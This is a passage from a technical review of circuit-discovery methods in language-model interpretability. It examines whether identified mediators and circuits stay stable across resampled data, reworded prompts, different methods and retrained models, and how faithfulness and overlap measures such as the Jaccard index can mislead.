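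Stricter criteria do make the resulting circuits more similar, but the circuits can still differ greatly. Chen and colleagues also ran Edge Pruning, another mask-learning method, which replaces excluded connections with values from corrupted prompts. The least similar pair of IOI circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.064 when the circuits only had to choose the right name, and 0.340 when they had to match the model's whole output distribution. Chen and colleagues object that the stricter objective retains connections that have nothing to do with the task.

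Part of the difference also arises because the search penalized overlap. Without that penalty, two IOI circuits from different random starting points had an index of 18.5%. At the level of whole units, the low-overlap pair had an index of 64.2%, but chance alone would give about 54% because each circuit used around 70% of all units. The 64.2% is therefore only weak evidence that the circuits merely connect the same heads differently.

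Chen and colleagues support their experiments with a counting theorem. If there are more circuits than distinguishable outputs, at least two circuits must produce nearly the same output. This shows that those circuits agree with each other, but the theorem assumes that they also agree with the full model. It also needs a very large number of circuits. In the theorem's simplified version of a transformer, GPT-2 small has 156 connections and so about 9 × 10⁴⁶ possible circuits. With ten distinguishable values per prompt, 47 prompts are enough for the possible outputs to outnumber the circuits.

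Real redundancy is still a plausible part of the explanation, since other experiments have found units that compensate for each other. If so, reporting several circuits would describe the model more accurately than choosing one. The evidence from GPT-2 shows that many sparse circuits can pass an accuracy test in isolation, but not that the intact model runs them side by side.

### Circuits with provable guarantees

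Hadad and colleagues use proofs over continuous ranges instead of tests on sampled prompts. A circuit is *input-robust* if its output stays within a tolerance δ of the model's for every input in a specified region, such as all images within a small distance of a given one. It is *patching-robust* if the same holds for all values of the excluded units that some input in the region could produce.

To prove input robustness, researchers join the model and a copy of the circuit into one network with a shared input. Verification software then searches for any input on which the two outputs differ by more than δ. If it proves that no such input exists, this gives a guarantee that testing a finite sample could not. For patching robustness, the model and the circuit receive separate inputs, and the model supplies the values of the units excluded from the circuit. In tests on image classifiers, tiny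 changes to the input made circuits selected by ordinary sampling unfaithful.

These guarantees address the sensitivity that Miller and colleagues found, at least within the chosen region. But they do not make a circuit unique. In the toy network from the previous section, v₁ alone and the pair v₂, v₄ both match the full network on every input, though they share no units. Both still match it when the excluded units are set to their values on any other input, because those values cancel.

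### Stating the assumptions behind a causal claim

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that papers on circuits should state the assumptions behind their causal claims. For activation patching, they list three: the circuit contains every causal pathway, patching does not activate a dormant parallel pathway, and the outcome measures the intended behaviour. A high faithfulness score does not show that these assumptions hold.

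They examined ten well-known interpretability papers, including those that introduced ACDC and the IOI circuit. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as causal support without stating the assumptions, and three did so partly. The other two did not, and both were critiques of existing methods.

The ten papers were not a random sample, and one person coded them. Two coders in a second audit of 30 papers also found no dedicated section, but they read only abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, where such a section could not appear. They also agreed poorly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (Cohen's κ of 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

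Lin and Liu propose that authors state whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would follow if it failed. They model this on econometrics, where researchers often cannot observe the effect they want to estimate. The comparison only partly fits neural networks, where patching measures the effect of an intervention directly and a claim about that effect needs few assumptions. The assumptions matter when researchers also claim that the circuit is how the model performs the task.

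Critics might object that the field is too young for formal rules, or that authors would fill the new sections with standard phrases. Lin and Liu accept the second risk and ask reviewers to look for assumptions that evidence could contradict. One such assumption is that the IOI circuit contains every pathway. A second faithful circuit with different connections would count against this assumption.

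## What does it mean for a mediator to be stable?

The term "stable mediator" has no agreed definition. It may mean that a unit's effect is about the same on every input, or that a search keeps finding the unit when the data change. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true when the other is false.

The closest thing to a formal definition of stability is for circuits. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) defines circuit stability as the consistency of a model's circuit across groups of subtasks within one task. This is a property of the model, and in three case studies it predicted how well models generalise, for example to longer problems. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux and colleagues) examines how much a circuit depends on the researcher. It distinguishes variance, which comes from the data sample,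 from robustness to the choice of method.

### The indirect effect as a random variable

Because the network is deterministic, a unit's natural indirect effect is a fixed number for any given pair of inputs. It varies only between pairs, so for a pair drawn at random from a population, it is a random variable with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A dataset gives only an estimate of μ, and approximate methods such as attribution patching add further error.

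Six senses of "stable" follow from asking what changes and what should stay the same.

| Sense | What changes | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| The effect keeps its size and sign | input pair | coefficient of variation, σ/\|μ\| |
| A search selects the unit again | sample of data | selection frequency |
| A search finds the same set again | sample of data | Jaccard index |
| The set stays faithful | kind of input | transferred faithfulness |
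| The result survives another method | method or settings | Jaccard index or rank correlation |
| The same role reappears | trained network | share of networks with such a unit |

### Size and sign

If a unit has an effect of 1 on half the inputs and 3 on the other half, its mean is 2, its standard deviation is 1 and its coefficient of variation is 0.5.

If a unit has an effect of +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the rest, its mean effect is 0 and its coefficient of variation is undefined. If the split is 55% to 45%, the mean is 0.1 and the coefficient is about 10. A search that ranks units by average effect would drop the evenly split unit along with units that do nothing, even though it mediates an effect of size 1 on every input. The mean absolute effect (1 in both cases) and the share of inputs with each sign are therefore worth reporting.

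Some sign flips come from how the analyst codes the outcome. Suppose a unit carries grammatical number, and the outcome is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Patching in a plural value raises the outcome by 1, and patching in a singular value lowers it by 1, so the average effect over a balanced dataset is 0. If the outcome is instead the logit of the verb that fits the clean sentence minus the logit of the other verb, the effect is −1 every time. Recoding does not remove the sign flips if the unit pushes the model toward the right answer on some prompts and away from it on others.

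### Selection and overlap

A unit's selection frequency is the share of resampled datasets on which a search selects it. Researchers can estimate this frequency by bootstrapping or by deleting examples at random. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses random deletion to obtain guarantees, which a later section covers.

A unit can have a high selection frequency even if its effect varies widely across inputs. Suppose a search averages over 1,000 pairs and keeps every unit with an average effect above 0.8. A unit with a mean effect of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 has a standard error of about 0.06, so the search selects it almost every time. Yet if its effects follow a normal distribution, they are negative on 31% of inputs. A second unit, with a mean of exactly 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.08, has a much steadier effect, but the search selects it only about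 half the time because its mean equals the threshold.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measures recurrence across single inputs rather than resampled datasets. It builds a circuit for each of 1,000 examples from the 10% of units with the highest EAP-IG scores, then identifies the units that appear in at least half of these circuits. These shared units made up a median of 88.6% of an example's circuit when the units were attention heads and MLP blocks, but 3.9% when they were single neurons. Recurrence alone is weak evidence that units are specific to a task, since ablating one task's shared heads and blocks damaged other tasks about as much as the task itself. The few shared neurons were much more specific to their own task.

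The Jaccard index compares whole sets. Two ten-member sets that share seven members have 13 distinct members between them, so they score 7/13, or 0.54. Sharing eight gives 8/12, or 0.67, and sharing nine gives 9/11, or 0.82. They would therefore have to share at least nine members to reach the threshold of 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose (see the next section).

The index depends on the sizes of the sets. Two random sets of ten heads from the 144 in GPT-2 small would score about 0.04, but two random sets of half the heads each would score about 0.33. A set of ten that lies entirely within a set of twenty scores only 0.5. The index also ignores how much each member matters. If sets of ten always share the same seven units but the other three change each time, any two sets score 0.54, although the seven have a selection frequency of 1. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that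 a weighted measure might reveal such a stable core.

### New inputs, methods and models

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, measure transfer between variants of a task. They find circuit Cᵢ on variant i and circuit Cⱼ on variant j, test both on new prompts from variant j, and compute the shortfall

f(Cⱼ, Dⱼ) − f(Cᵢ, Dⱼ),

where f is faithfulness and Dⱼ is the test set. They count a failure only if the shortfall exceeds the noise that they estimate by bootstrapping the test sets. Comparing two circuits on the same prompts matters, because a variant may be harder for any circuit of that size.

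Transfer does not always work in both directions. Among 136 pairs of variants, both circuits transferred in 43, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In one task, the model read a list of objects and the boxes that held them, then had to say what was in a particular box. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

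Changes of method are harder to interpret, because some of them change the effect being measured. Noising and denoising measure different effects, and so do patching experiments with different corrupted inputs, so different results do not necessarily indicate instability. But two approximations of the same effect should agree. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares EAP-IG with relevance patching and finds an average Jaccard index of only 0.23 between their circuits of heads and blocks for the same task. Pairs of EAP-IG circuits for different tasks have an average index of 0.56, so the choice of method made more difference than the choice of task.

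Even the Jaccard index can't be applied directly to retrained models, because training from a new random start can put the same function in a different head, and reordering an MLP's neurons, along with their weights, leaves its output unchanged. Researchers first have to match units by role, such as "copies the right name to the output", and then count how many models contain a unit with that role. The result depends on how strictly they define the role.

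### How the senses come apart

Two sets with no members in common can both be faithful. If either of two redundant units is enough to produce the behaviour, each is a faithful set by itself, and the two sets have a Jaccard index of 0.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* provides a less extreme case in trained models. The models had to continue a repeated sequence of unrelated words, producing "D" after "A B C D … A B C". The study drew the words from four bands, from rare to very common in the training data, and added a control that sampled words by their frequency. It extracted three circuits for each condition in each of five Pythia models, for a total of 75. Circuits from different bands had different connections, but those connections also helped on other bands. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

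In small transformers trained to copy under one cue and answer from memory under another, the same procedure detected real differences between the circuits in both structure and function. For the word-frequency circuits, it could have missed accuracy advantages smaller than about 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model. It also did not examine differences between token positions, or between features within a head or block.

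A search can also select the same mediators in every resample even though they are not faithful on other kinds of input. Suppose a model answers short questions through unit A and long ones through unit B. A search on short questions finds A in every resample, so the selection frequency and Jaccard index are both 1. On long questions, the same set has a faithfulness of 0. Resampling cannot reveal this failure, because every resample contains only short questions.

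Overlap does not predict transfer well either. In the experiments by Rai and colleagues, the median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way. Only the few pairs that failed in both directions had a lower median, 0.45.

A set of mediators can become faithful on more kinds of input by combining separate mechanisms. In Llama 3.1 8B, Rai and colleagues found one circuit for addition and another for the boxes task. The addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, and the boxes circuit scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit of the same size found on a mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, but nearly all its connections came from the two separate circuits. High faithfulness on every kind of input therefore does not show that the model handles all inputs the same way.

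### Moderated mediation

Statisticians have a name for an indirect effect that depends on a third variable: moderated mediation. The third variable, the moderator W, can change how strongly the cause affects the mediator, how strongly the mediator affects the outcome, or both. In a simple model,

M = (a₁ + a₂W)X

Y = cX + (b₁ + b₂W)M,

and the indirect effect of raising X from 0 to 1 is (a₁ + a₂W)(b₁ + b₂W). The 3XM term in the first section is a related case, in which the cause itself acts as the moderator.

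The unit with the flipping sign fits this model. Let a₁ = 1, a₂ = 0, b₁ = 1 and b₂ = −2, and let W be 0 for active sentences and 1 for passive ones. The indirect effect is 1 for active sentences and −1 for passive ones. Its standard deviation is 1 over an equal mixture of the two, but 0 within each kind of sentence. The effect is therefore stable given W, and reporting both effects is more informative than reporting an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 1.

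In a network, an analyst can also tell which part of the causal path changes. If the unit's value shifts by the same amount in both kinds of sentence, the difference arises in the later layers that use that value. Finding W is harder, because the relevant property of the prompt may be one that nobody thought to label.

### Invariance and transportability

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) uses stability as evidence of causation. Predictions from a causal model generally work as well after an intervention as before it, while predictions from correlations can fail badly. The method keeps all the models whose predictive accuracy is the same on data from several settings. The causal model is among them with high probability.

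Stability here means that the rule linking causes to the outcome stays the same, though the size of the indirect effect can vary. Suppose Y = 2M in two equally common settings, but changing the input raises M by 1 in the first and by 3 in the second. The indirect effects are then 2 and 6, with a coefficient of variation of 0.5, even though later layers use M in the same way in both settings.

Transportability concerns whether an effect measured in one population also holds in another. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call it a licence to transfer experimental results to a population where researchers can only observe. They complain that researchers usually list threats to generalisation instead of stating the assumptions that would justify it, partly because explicit assumptions invite criticism. They mark on a causal diagram where the populations may differ, then work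 out whether the effect in the second population can still be calculated. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) formally defines an effect as transportable if observations and experiments in the first population, together with observations in the second, uniquely determine the effect in the second population in every model that fits the diagram.

In the example with active and passive sentences, suppose new text contains 90% active sentences and differs in no other relevant way. The average effect is then 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · (−1) = 0.8, although it was 0 in the original mixture. This calculation fails if the unit's effect within active sentences is also different in the new text. With a network, researchers can check this by patching on the new text. They need transport assumptions mainly for inputs they do not yet have, such as those a model will receive after release.

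### Which claims do interventions support?

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that many claims about networks go further than their evidence. They use Pearl's ladder of three kinds of causal question:

- association: does a unit's activity correlate with the behaviour?
- intervention: does changing the unit change the behaviour?
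- counterfactual: for this particular input, would the output have been different if the unit had been different?

Evidence for one causal claim does not by itself establish a stronger one. If patching head 6 of layer 9 changes a model's answers in the indirect object task, researchers can conclude that intervening on this head changes the behaviour under the tested conditions, but not that the head is *the* mechanism, since other routes may exist, or that the result holds for all similar prompts. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state the quantity they are estimating, the interventions they allow, and which rival explanations their evidence does not distinguish.

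A pilot study of 186 claims in 50 papers found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence. The result depends on how the labellers interpreted verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some authors may use more loosely.

Rerunning a network on the same input with a changed activation shows what the output would have been with that activation, as explained in the first section. The argument that ordinary patching lacks the structural model required for a counterfactual claim therefore seems too strict for individual units. The argument is stronger when the claim concerns a concept such as honesty, because researchers must then also show that the activation they changed represents that concept and nothing else.

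A pragmatic alternative, which Joshi and colleagues attribute to Neel Nanda and others, is to judge methods by their success on well-chosen test tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that such success is informative only if it carries over to the real goal, and they point to model edits that stop working when someone paraphrases the prompt. They blame these failures on unexamined transport assumptions. They acknowledge that it is still an open question whether their framework can predict such failures.

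### When a changing mediator is a fact about the model

A finding may be correct even if the mediators change with the input. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) traced circuits for single prompts in the indirect object task and found that they formed distinct clusters. Heads received systematically different signals in different clusters, which corresponded to different ways of identifying the right name. Across languages, the model reused many of the same heads, but the signals between them were often specific to a language, so a list of heads would look stable even though the signals changed.

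Wu, Tonin and Cevher also found circuits that differed between sentence patterns, and they suggest defining a task as the set of inputs that use the same circuit. They still regard the variation as a weakness of current models, because a single algorithm would be more compact and make the models easier to steer. In one example, they found a circuit on one sentence and patched it in another to encourage plural verbs, but the model favoured singular verbs instead.

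Finding different circuits does not prove that the mechanisms differ, as the word-frequency experiments show. Repeating the search on one kind of prompt indicates how much the circuits vary because of the search itself. If the circuits for two kinds of prompt differ by more than this, and each circuit fails on the other's prompts, the model probably uses different mediators for the two kinds. Averaging over both kinds would then hide the difference.

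## Do mediators stay the same when data are resampled, prompts reworded or settings changed?

Mediators often change, but how much depends on the size of the circuits, which prompts the analyst averages over, and how the comparison treats weak connections. The most systematic evidence comes from Méloux and colleagues, who ran searches on IOI, subject-verb agreement and Greater-than, using GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 1B and its instruction-tuned version.

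### Variation between prompts

The effect of a single connection varies from prompt to prompt, even when no search for mediators is involved. When Méloux and colleagues measured exact effects in GPT-2 small, the coefficients of variation were near 0.5. With EAP, the gradient-based estimate, they were often above 1, because EAP shrank the mean effect even more than the standard deviation.

If effects follow a normal distribution, a connection with a coefficient of variation of 0.5 has the opposite of its usual sign on about 2% of prompts, and one with a coefficient of 1 on about 16%. The coefficient also determines how many prompts a search needs, because the standard error of an average over n prompts, as a share of the mean, is the coefficient divided by √n. Reducing it to 5% takes 100 prompts at a coefficient of 0.5 and 400 at 1. Some of the instability of gradient-based circuits therefore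 comes from the estimator rather than the network.

### New samples and new wording

Méloux and colleagues then ran EAP-IG on 100 bootstrap datasets drawn from an original dataset, on newly generated datasets, and on paraphrased prompts. They started each circuit with the 30 highest-scoring connections and added more until a path led from the input to the output. *Circuit error* is the share of prompts on which the circuit's prediction differs from the full model's.

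Their published averages do not all cover the same experiments. They did not paraphrase the agreement prompts, so the paraphrase average covers five combinations of model and task, while the other two cover eight. The last two columns show the averages recalculated for the five combinations that all three cover.

| Change of data | Jaccard index | Circuit error | Jaccard index, same five | Circuit error, same five |
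|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 0.440 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.300 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 0.150 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Circuits from paraphrased prompts seem to have half the error of circuits from new datasets, but this is almost entirely because the agreement task is missing. Overlap under the bootstrap is low, and it is even lower on the shared combinations, so a missing task does not explain it.

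Circuits in GPT-2 small were more stable and more accurate than those in the Llama models, and instruction tuning made no systematic difference. However, GPT-2's perfect overlap of 1.00 on subject-verb agreement means little, because the circuit had only one connection, which must run directly from the input to the output. The prompts were as short as "The worker", so the last word already showed whether the verb should be singular or plural.

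Overlap was also a poor guide to accuracy. Under the bootstrap, the agreement circuits in the two Llama models had Jaccard indices of 0.66 and 0.69 but disagreed with the full model on 75–80% of prompts. The Greater-than circuits overlapped less, at 0.42 and 0.33, but disagreed on only 21%. The search stops as soon as it finds a connected path, even if that path doesn't reproduce the model's behaviour, so it can return the same inadequate circuit repeatedly.

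### Why does the bootstrap look worse than fresh data?

Méloux and colleagues take the bootstrap result as a sign that EAP-IG is highly sensitive to the particular sample. But in theory, circuits found on two bootstrap datasets should differ about as much as circuits found on two newly collected datasets of the same size. With n prompts, the average effect varies by about σ/√n in both cases, around the original sample's average for bootstrap datasets and around the population average for new ones.

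The results for Llama 3.2 1B suggest that the two comparisons used different kinds of data.

| Task | Jaccard, bootstrap | Jaccard, new datasets | Error, bootstrap | Error, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

On IOI, the error was 0.66 with the bootstrap and 0.15 with new datasets. A single search on the original dataset gave 0.65, close to the bootstrap result. The original prompts came from Hanna and colleagues. The new ones came from a generator by Kevin Wang and colleagues and were probably easier for a small circuit to handle.

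This cannot be the whole explanation, because on Greater-than the overlap rises while the error hardly changes. A difference in dataset size could explain the rise. In vision transformers, *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found that circuits from repeated runs agreed more as the dataset grew. The figure of 0.561 is therefore best read as a result about the original datasets, not as evidence that resampling reduces overlap more than new data does.

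### Changing the estimator, the aggregation or the noise

The analyst's settings can matter more than the data. Méloux and colleagues ran seven versions of the search on the instruction-tuned Llama model and compared each circuit with the median circuit for the task. The default version of EAP-IG blends the input embeddings, adds up the scores and patches in values from corrupted prompts. Each of the other rows shows a version with one of these choices changed.

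| Version of the search | Greater-than | IOI | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default EAP-IG | 0.571 | 0.182 | 1.000 |
| EAP | 0.417 | 0.286 | 0.536 |
| EAP-IG that blends activations | 0.098 | 0.125 | 0.531 |
| Gradients at the two endpoints only | 0.419 | 0.071 | 0.577 |
| Median score instead of the sum | 0.086 | 1.000 | 0.840 |
| Mean ablation | 1.000 | 0.182 | 0.960 |
| Mean ablation by token position | 0.298 | 1.000 | 0.808 |

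The lowest Jaccard indices come from very small circuits. On Greater-than, taking the median score gave a circuit of 10 connections, and the median circuit had 28. An index of 0.086 means they shared three. On IOI, where the index was 0.071, the circuits had nine and six connections and shared one.

These differences hardly affected the error. The two Greater-than circuits that shared three connections had errors of 0.20 and 0.19. The two IOI circuits both had an error of 0.69, so both failed on most prompts.

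The first five rows should agree because they all estimate effects of the same patch, whereas the two rows with mean ablation measure a different effect. The disagreement also extends beyond the EAP family. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, ACDC and EAP-IG circuits of equal size had Jaccard indices between 0.28 and 0.60, depending on the model.

Méloux and colleagues also corrupted the prompts for GPT-2 small by adding noise to the token embeddings, at strengths from 0.01 to 5. Stronger noise generally raised the error and lowered the overlap between circuits. Above 0.5 the overlap rose again but the circuits performed poorly, which is another case of a search settling on a circuit that does not work. The relative variation peaked at a strength of about 0.2, where the error was still fairly low, and they suggest this strength as a starting point for stress tests of GPT-2 small.

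### Does low overlap hide a stable core?

Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose an average Jaccard index of 0.8 as the threshold for a stable circuit. Under the bootstrap, only the circuit for agreement in GPT-2, which has a single connection, meets this threshold. With new datasets, four of the eight combinations meet it, one of them only after rounding.

The threshold is especially strict for small circuits, because two circuits of equal size with fewer than nine connections each pass only if they are identical. Most of the circuits compared across settings had between 1 and 33 connections.

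Differences in circuit size can make the Jaccard index much lower. For IOI in the base Llama model, EAP-IG returned seven connections with its default settings and 448 when it used only the gradients at the two endpoints. The two circuits have a Jaccard index of 0.016, the highest possible at these sizes, so the larger circuit must contain all seven connections. It therefore helps to report *containment*, the share of the smaller circuit that lies in the larger, and to compare the overlap with chance. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which trains models further so that fewer connections carry a behaviour, does both. Its IOI circuits from different random seeds had a median Jaccard index of 0.53, which was 205 times the value for random circuits of the same sizes, and a median containment of 0.93.

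Méloux and colleagues name their equal weighting of connections and their reliance on EAP-type methods as limitations. A few connections recurred in over 80% of their circuits, which hints at a stable core. *CIRCUS* (2026) found a similar pattern across 25 combinations of settings. Only 2.5% of connections appeared under all 25, and 73% appeared under fewer than half. Connections that appeared under all 25 had, on average, about 70 times the influence of those that appeared under only one. Stability was less closely related to the measured effect of ablating a connection, with a rank correlation of 0.29.

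*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extends this to ACDC, a method outside the EAP family, with word-copying experiments that ran ACDC on three new draws of words for each frequency band. The average Jaccard index between the resulting circuits fell from 0.795 in the smallest Pythia model (70 million parameters) to 0.385 in the largest (1.4 billion). In the largest model, only 21–27% of connections appeared in all three circuits.

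Yet each circuit was about as accurate on another draw as on its own, with a ratio between 0.990 and 1.017 depending on the model. Of the connections that ACDC selected in every frequency band, 57–82% appeared in all three draws, compared with 1–2% of those selected in a single band. For this task, then, overlap is low mostly because ACDC selects different connections that can substitute for one another, around a fairly constant core. The same conclusion cannot be drawn about the IOI circuits in Llama 3.2 1B, because under the bootstrap their output did not match the model's on 66% of prompts.

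### Different templates, different circuits

Wu, Tonin and Cevher changed the template, the fixed sentence pattern into which words are inserted, whereas the word-copying study changed only the words. They took 1,000 prompts from one task and used CEAP, their conductance-based method, to find a separate circuit for each. They made the circuits just large enough for the average faithfulness error to fall below 0.2, then calculated the Jaccard index for every pair of circuits.

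For agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. If noise in the single-prompt scores had caused the differences between groups, circuits within each group would also have had little overlap.

The circuits also depended on the template in the other two tasks and in Pythia-160M, though sometimes less sharply. The Greater-than templates differ only in the tens digit of the starting year, and in GPT-2 small their circuits formed a continuum without clear groups. On IOI in GPT-2 small, even circuits of 6,000 connections, about a fifth of the network, missed the faithfulness target.

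Some of these templates differ in more than wording. Wu, Tonin and Cevher compare "The senators like to watch television shows and" with "The teachers the parent", two prompts that a person may regard as the same task, subject-verb agreement. In the first, the model has to carry the grammatical number of "senators" across six words. In the second, the next verb agrees with "parent", the last word of the prompt, so the model doesn't have to move information over a long distance.

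The circuits for these two prompts had 712 and 754 connections and a Jaccard index of 0.126. This overlap is low, but about eleven times what random circuits of these sizes would give. The circuits transferred in one direction only. With the circuit from the "parent" prompt, the model kept 73% of its preference for the right verb on the "senators" prompt. With the circuit from the "senators" prompt, its preference on the "parent" prompt changed from 0.120 in favour of the right verb to 0.224 in favour of the wrong one.

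Wu, Tonin and Cevher conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because nobody can test every template, and that steering a model through a task circuit may fail on untested wording. The failed transfer shows that this can happen, but only for one pair of templates. The word-copying results show that circuits with little overlap can still substitute for each other, so transfer results between all the templates would be stronger evidence than the overlaps.

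They also tested whether sparse training makes circuits more consistent across templates, since a network with few non-zero weights might have to reuse one circuit for every template. They used small models of Python code that Leo Gao and colleagues had trained with most weights at zero. The two tasks were closing a string with the right quotation mark and telling what follows "else" from what follows "elif". All circuits contained about 5.2% of the connections. The table gives the average Jaccard index between circuits for different templates.

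| Model | Quotation marks | "else" or "elif" |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.369 | 0.393 |
| Sparse, 14.8 million non-zero weights | 0.306 | 0.363 |
| Sparse, 3.7 million | 0.312 | 0.392 |
| Sparse, 0.9 million | 0.342 | 0.450 |

The sparse model with 3.7 million non-zero weights comes closest to the dense one in predictive performance, but its circuits overlapped no more than the dense model's did. Making the sparse models sparser raised the overlap between circuits for different templates, but also between circuits for different tasks. The models may simply reuse their remaining connections for more purposes, without merging their methods for different templates. When training also made the activations sparse, the overlap was lower still, at 0.21–0.26 for quotation marks.

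### Can both findings about rewording be right?

Wu, Tonin and Cevher cite the earlier study as showing that paraphrases can produce dramatically different circuits. But in that study, the average overlap for paraphrases was 0.799, higher than for the other two changes of data. The two findings are compatible because one study averaged effects over a whole dataset before selecting a circuit, while the other selected a circuit for each prompt.

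Suppose half the prompts use unit A and the other half use unit B. Each unit has an effect of 4 on the prompts that use it and 0 on the rest. Over a balanced dataset, each has an average effect of 2, so a search for two units returns A and B. It returns the same units after any rewording that preserves the balance, so the Jaccard index between the original and new results is 1. Circuits for single prompts contain either A or B, and the index between a circuit with A and one with B is 0. If a rewording made every prompt use B, the averaged circuit would change too.

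An overlap of 0.80 between averaged circuits is evidence that a search over a similar mixture of prompts will return a similar circuit, although any particular prompt may use only part of that circuit. The near-zero overlap between single-prompt circuits is evidence that the model relies on different connections for different templates, but it does not show that rewording the dataset will change an averaged circuit.

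The studies differ in other ways that make it unwise to compare their numbers directly. The paraphrase experiment left out agreement, the task in which the two groups of templates barely overlapped. Most of the averaged circuits were also far smaller than the single-prompt circuits, which had several hundred connections for agreement.

### Very poor scores on single prompts

As Miller and colleagues found for the IOI circuit, a circuit that is faithful on average can still get extreme scores on individual prompts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher measure this by *unfaithfulness*, the gap between faithfulness and 1:

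U = |1 − q/Q|,

where Q is the change in the model's outcome between the corrupted and the clean prompt, and q is the same change with only the circuit intact. On one agreement template in GPT-2 small, most prompts had low scores with circuits of about 826 connections, but one scored about 20. Averaging over dissimilar prompts was not to blame, since each prompt had its own circuit.

Most of the extreme scores come from dividing by a very small Q, the same problem Wu and Barez encountered with multiple-choice questions. A gap of 0.20 between model and circuit gives a U of 20 if Q is 0.01, while a larger gap of 0.30 gives a U of only 0.375 if Q is 0.80. In the experiments, prompts with a small Q also tended to have a large U but a small absolute gap.

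Circuits of a fixed size capture a smaller share of weak responses because the contributions of the most important connections grow much more than those of the rest as the response gets stronger. Wu, Tonin and Cevher call this *selective contribution scaling*. For example, the top connections might contribute 8 on a strong prompt and 1 on a weak one, while the many minor connections together contribute 2 on both. A circuit made of the top connections then captures 80% of the strong response and 33% of the weak one, although it leaves out the same amount each time.

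Adding connections does not reliably improve the score for a single prompt. For the prompt that scored about 20, U was 0.267 with 31 connections and rose to about 80 at a larger size. A small circuit can match the model on one prompt by accident, then lose that match as added connections make it more like the model on other prompts. To reduce this noise, the study also gave each circuit the worst score found at its own size or any larger size.

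Wu, Tonin and Cevher therefore recommend adding up the changes over all prompts before dividing, which gives prompts with a small Q little weight. The pattern held for most templates in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. Greater-than was a partial exception, where the absolute gap first grew with Q and then shrank. The analysis of that trend left out the top 30% of each template's range of Q.

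## Do mediators carry over to new distributions and retrained models?

Mediators carry over only in part. A circuit found on one version of a task often explains the model's behavior on another version less well, and after further training a different head may perform the same function. Functions such as copying the right name recur more reliably than the particular heads and connections that perform them. In the broadest study of new inputs, Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of task variants and found that circuits transferred both ways in 43 pairs, one way in 86 and neither way in 7.

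### Thirty-two variants of four tasks

The last three columns count pairs of task variants, summed over the models. The pairs come from 32 variants of four tasks. The variants change the complexity, syntax or domain of a prompt but keep the rule for the right answer.

| Task | Variants | Examples of changes | Both ways | One way | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | 7 | three people, passive voice, "Person X" instead of a name | 3 | 14 | 4 |
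| Objects in boxes | 17 | more boxes, another box in the question, colours instead of letters | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | three numbers, a question in words | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 3 | longer patterns to match | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Rai and colleagues used GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, each only on tasks it could do reasonably well. For each variant they ran EAP-IG on 600 prompts, kept the top 5% of connections, and tested the circuit on 200 new prompts. They compared only variants that differ in one respect.

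The boxes task accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Of the other 35 pairs, circuits transferred both ways in 15, one way in 16 and neither way in 4. Circuits for repeated sequences always transferred, so changing the surface form of a prompt does not always require a new circuit.

The largest drop Rai and colleagues highlight is in the boxes task in Qwen, described earlier, from 0.93 on questions about the first object to 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Circuits for neighbouring positions had Jaccard indices of 0.60 to 0.76, compared with 0.41 for the first and eighth positions, and transfer also weakened gradually with distance. This looks more like a shifting mix of mechanisms than a switch from one to another. A 2025 study by Yoav Gur-Arieh, Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger, which Rai and colleagues cite, had already found three interacting mechanisms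 in this kind of task.

Some of the failures may have other causes. The allowance for noise came from resampling the test prompts without repeating the search, so it leaves out variation between circuits found on different samples of the same variant. GPT-2 small gave the right answer on only 61% of the IOI prompts with three people, and faithfulness scores are erratic where the model only slightly favors one answer. In GPT-2, circuits did not transfer in both directions between any pair of IOI variants.

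### What a mixed circuit contains

Rai and colleagues found a circuit in Llama using an equal mixture of addition and boxes prompts. This mixed-task circuit was faithful to both tasks, although neither single-task circuit worked on the other task. The mixed-task circuit matched the addition circuit on addition (0.92) and scored higher than the boxes circuit on boxes (0.70 against 0.60).

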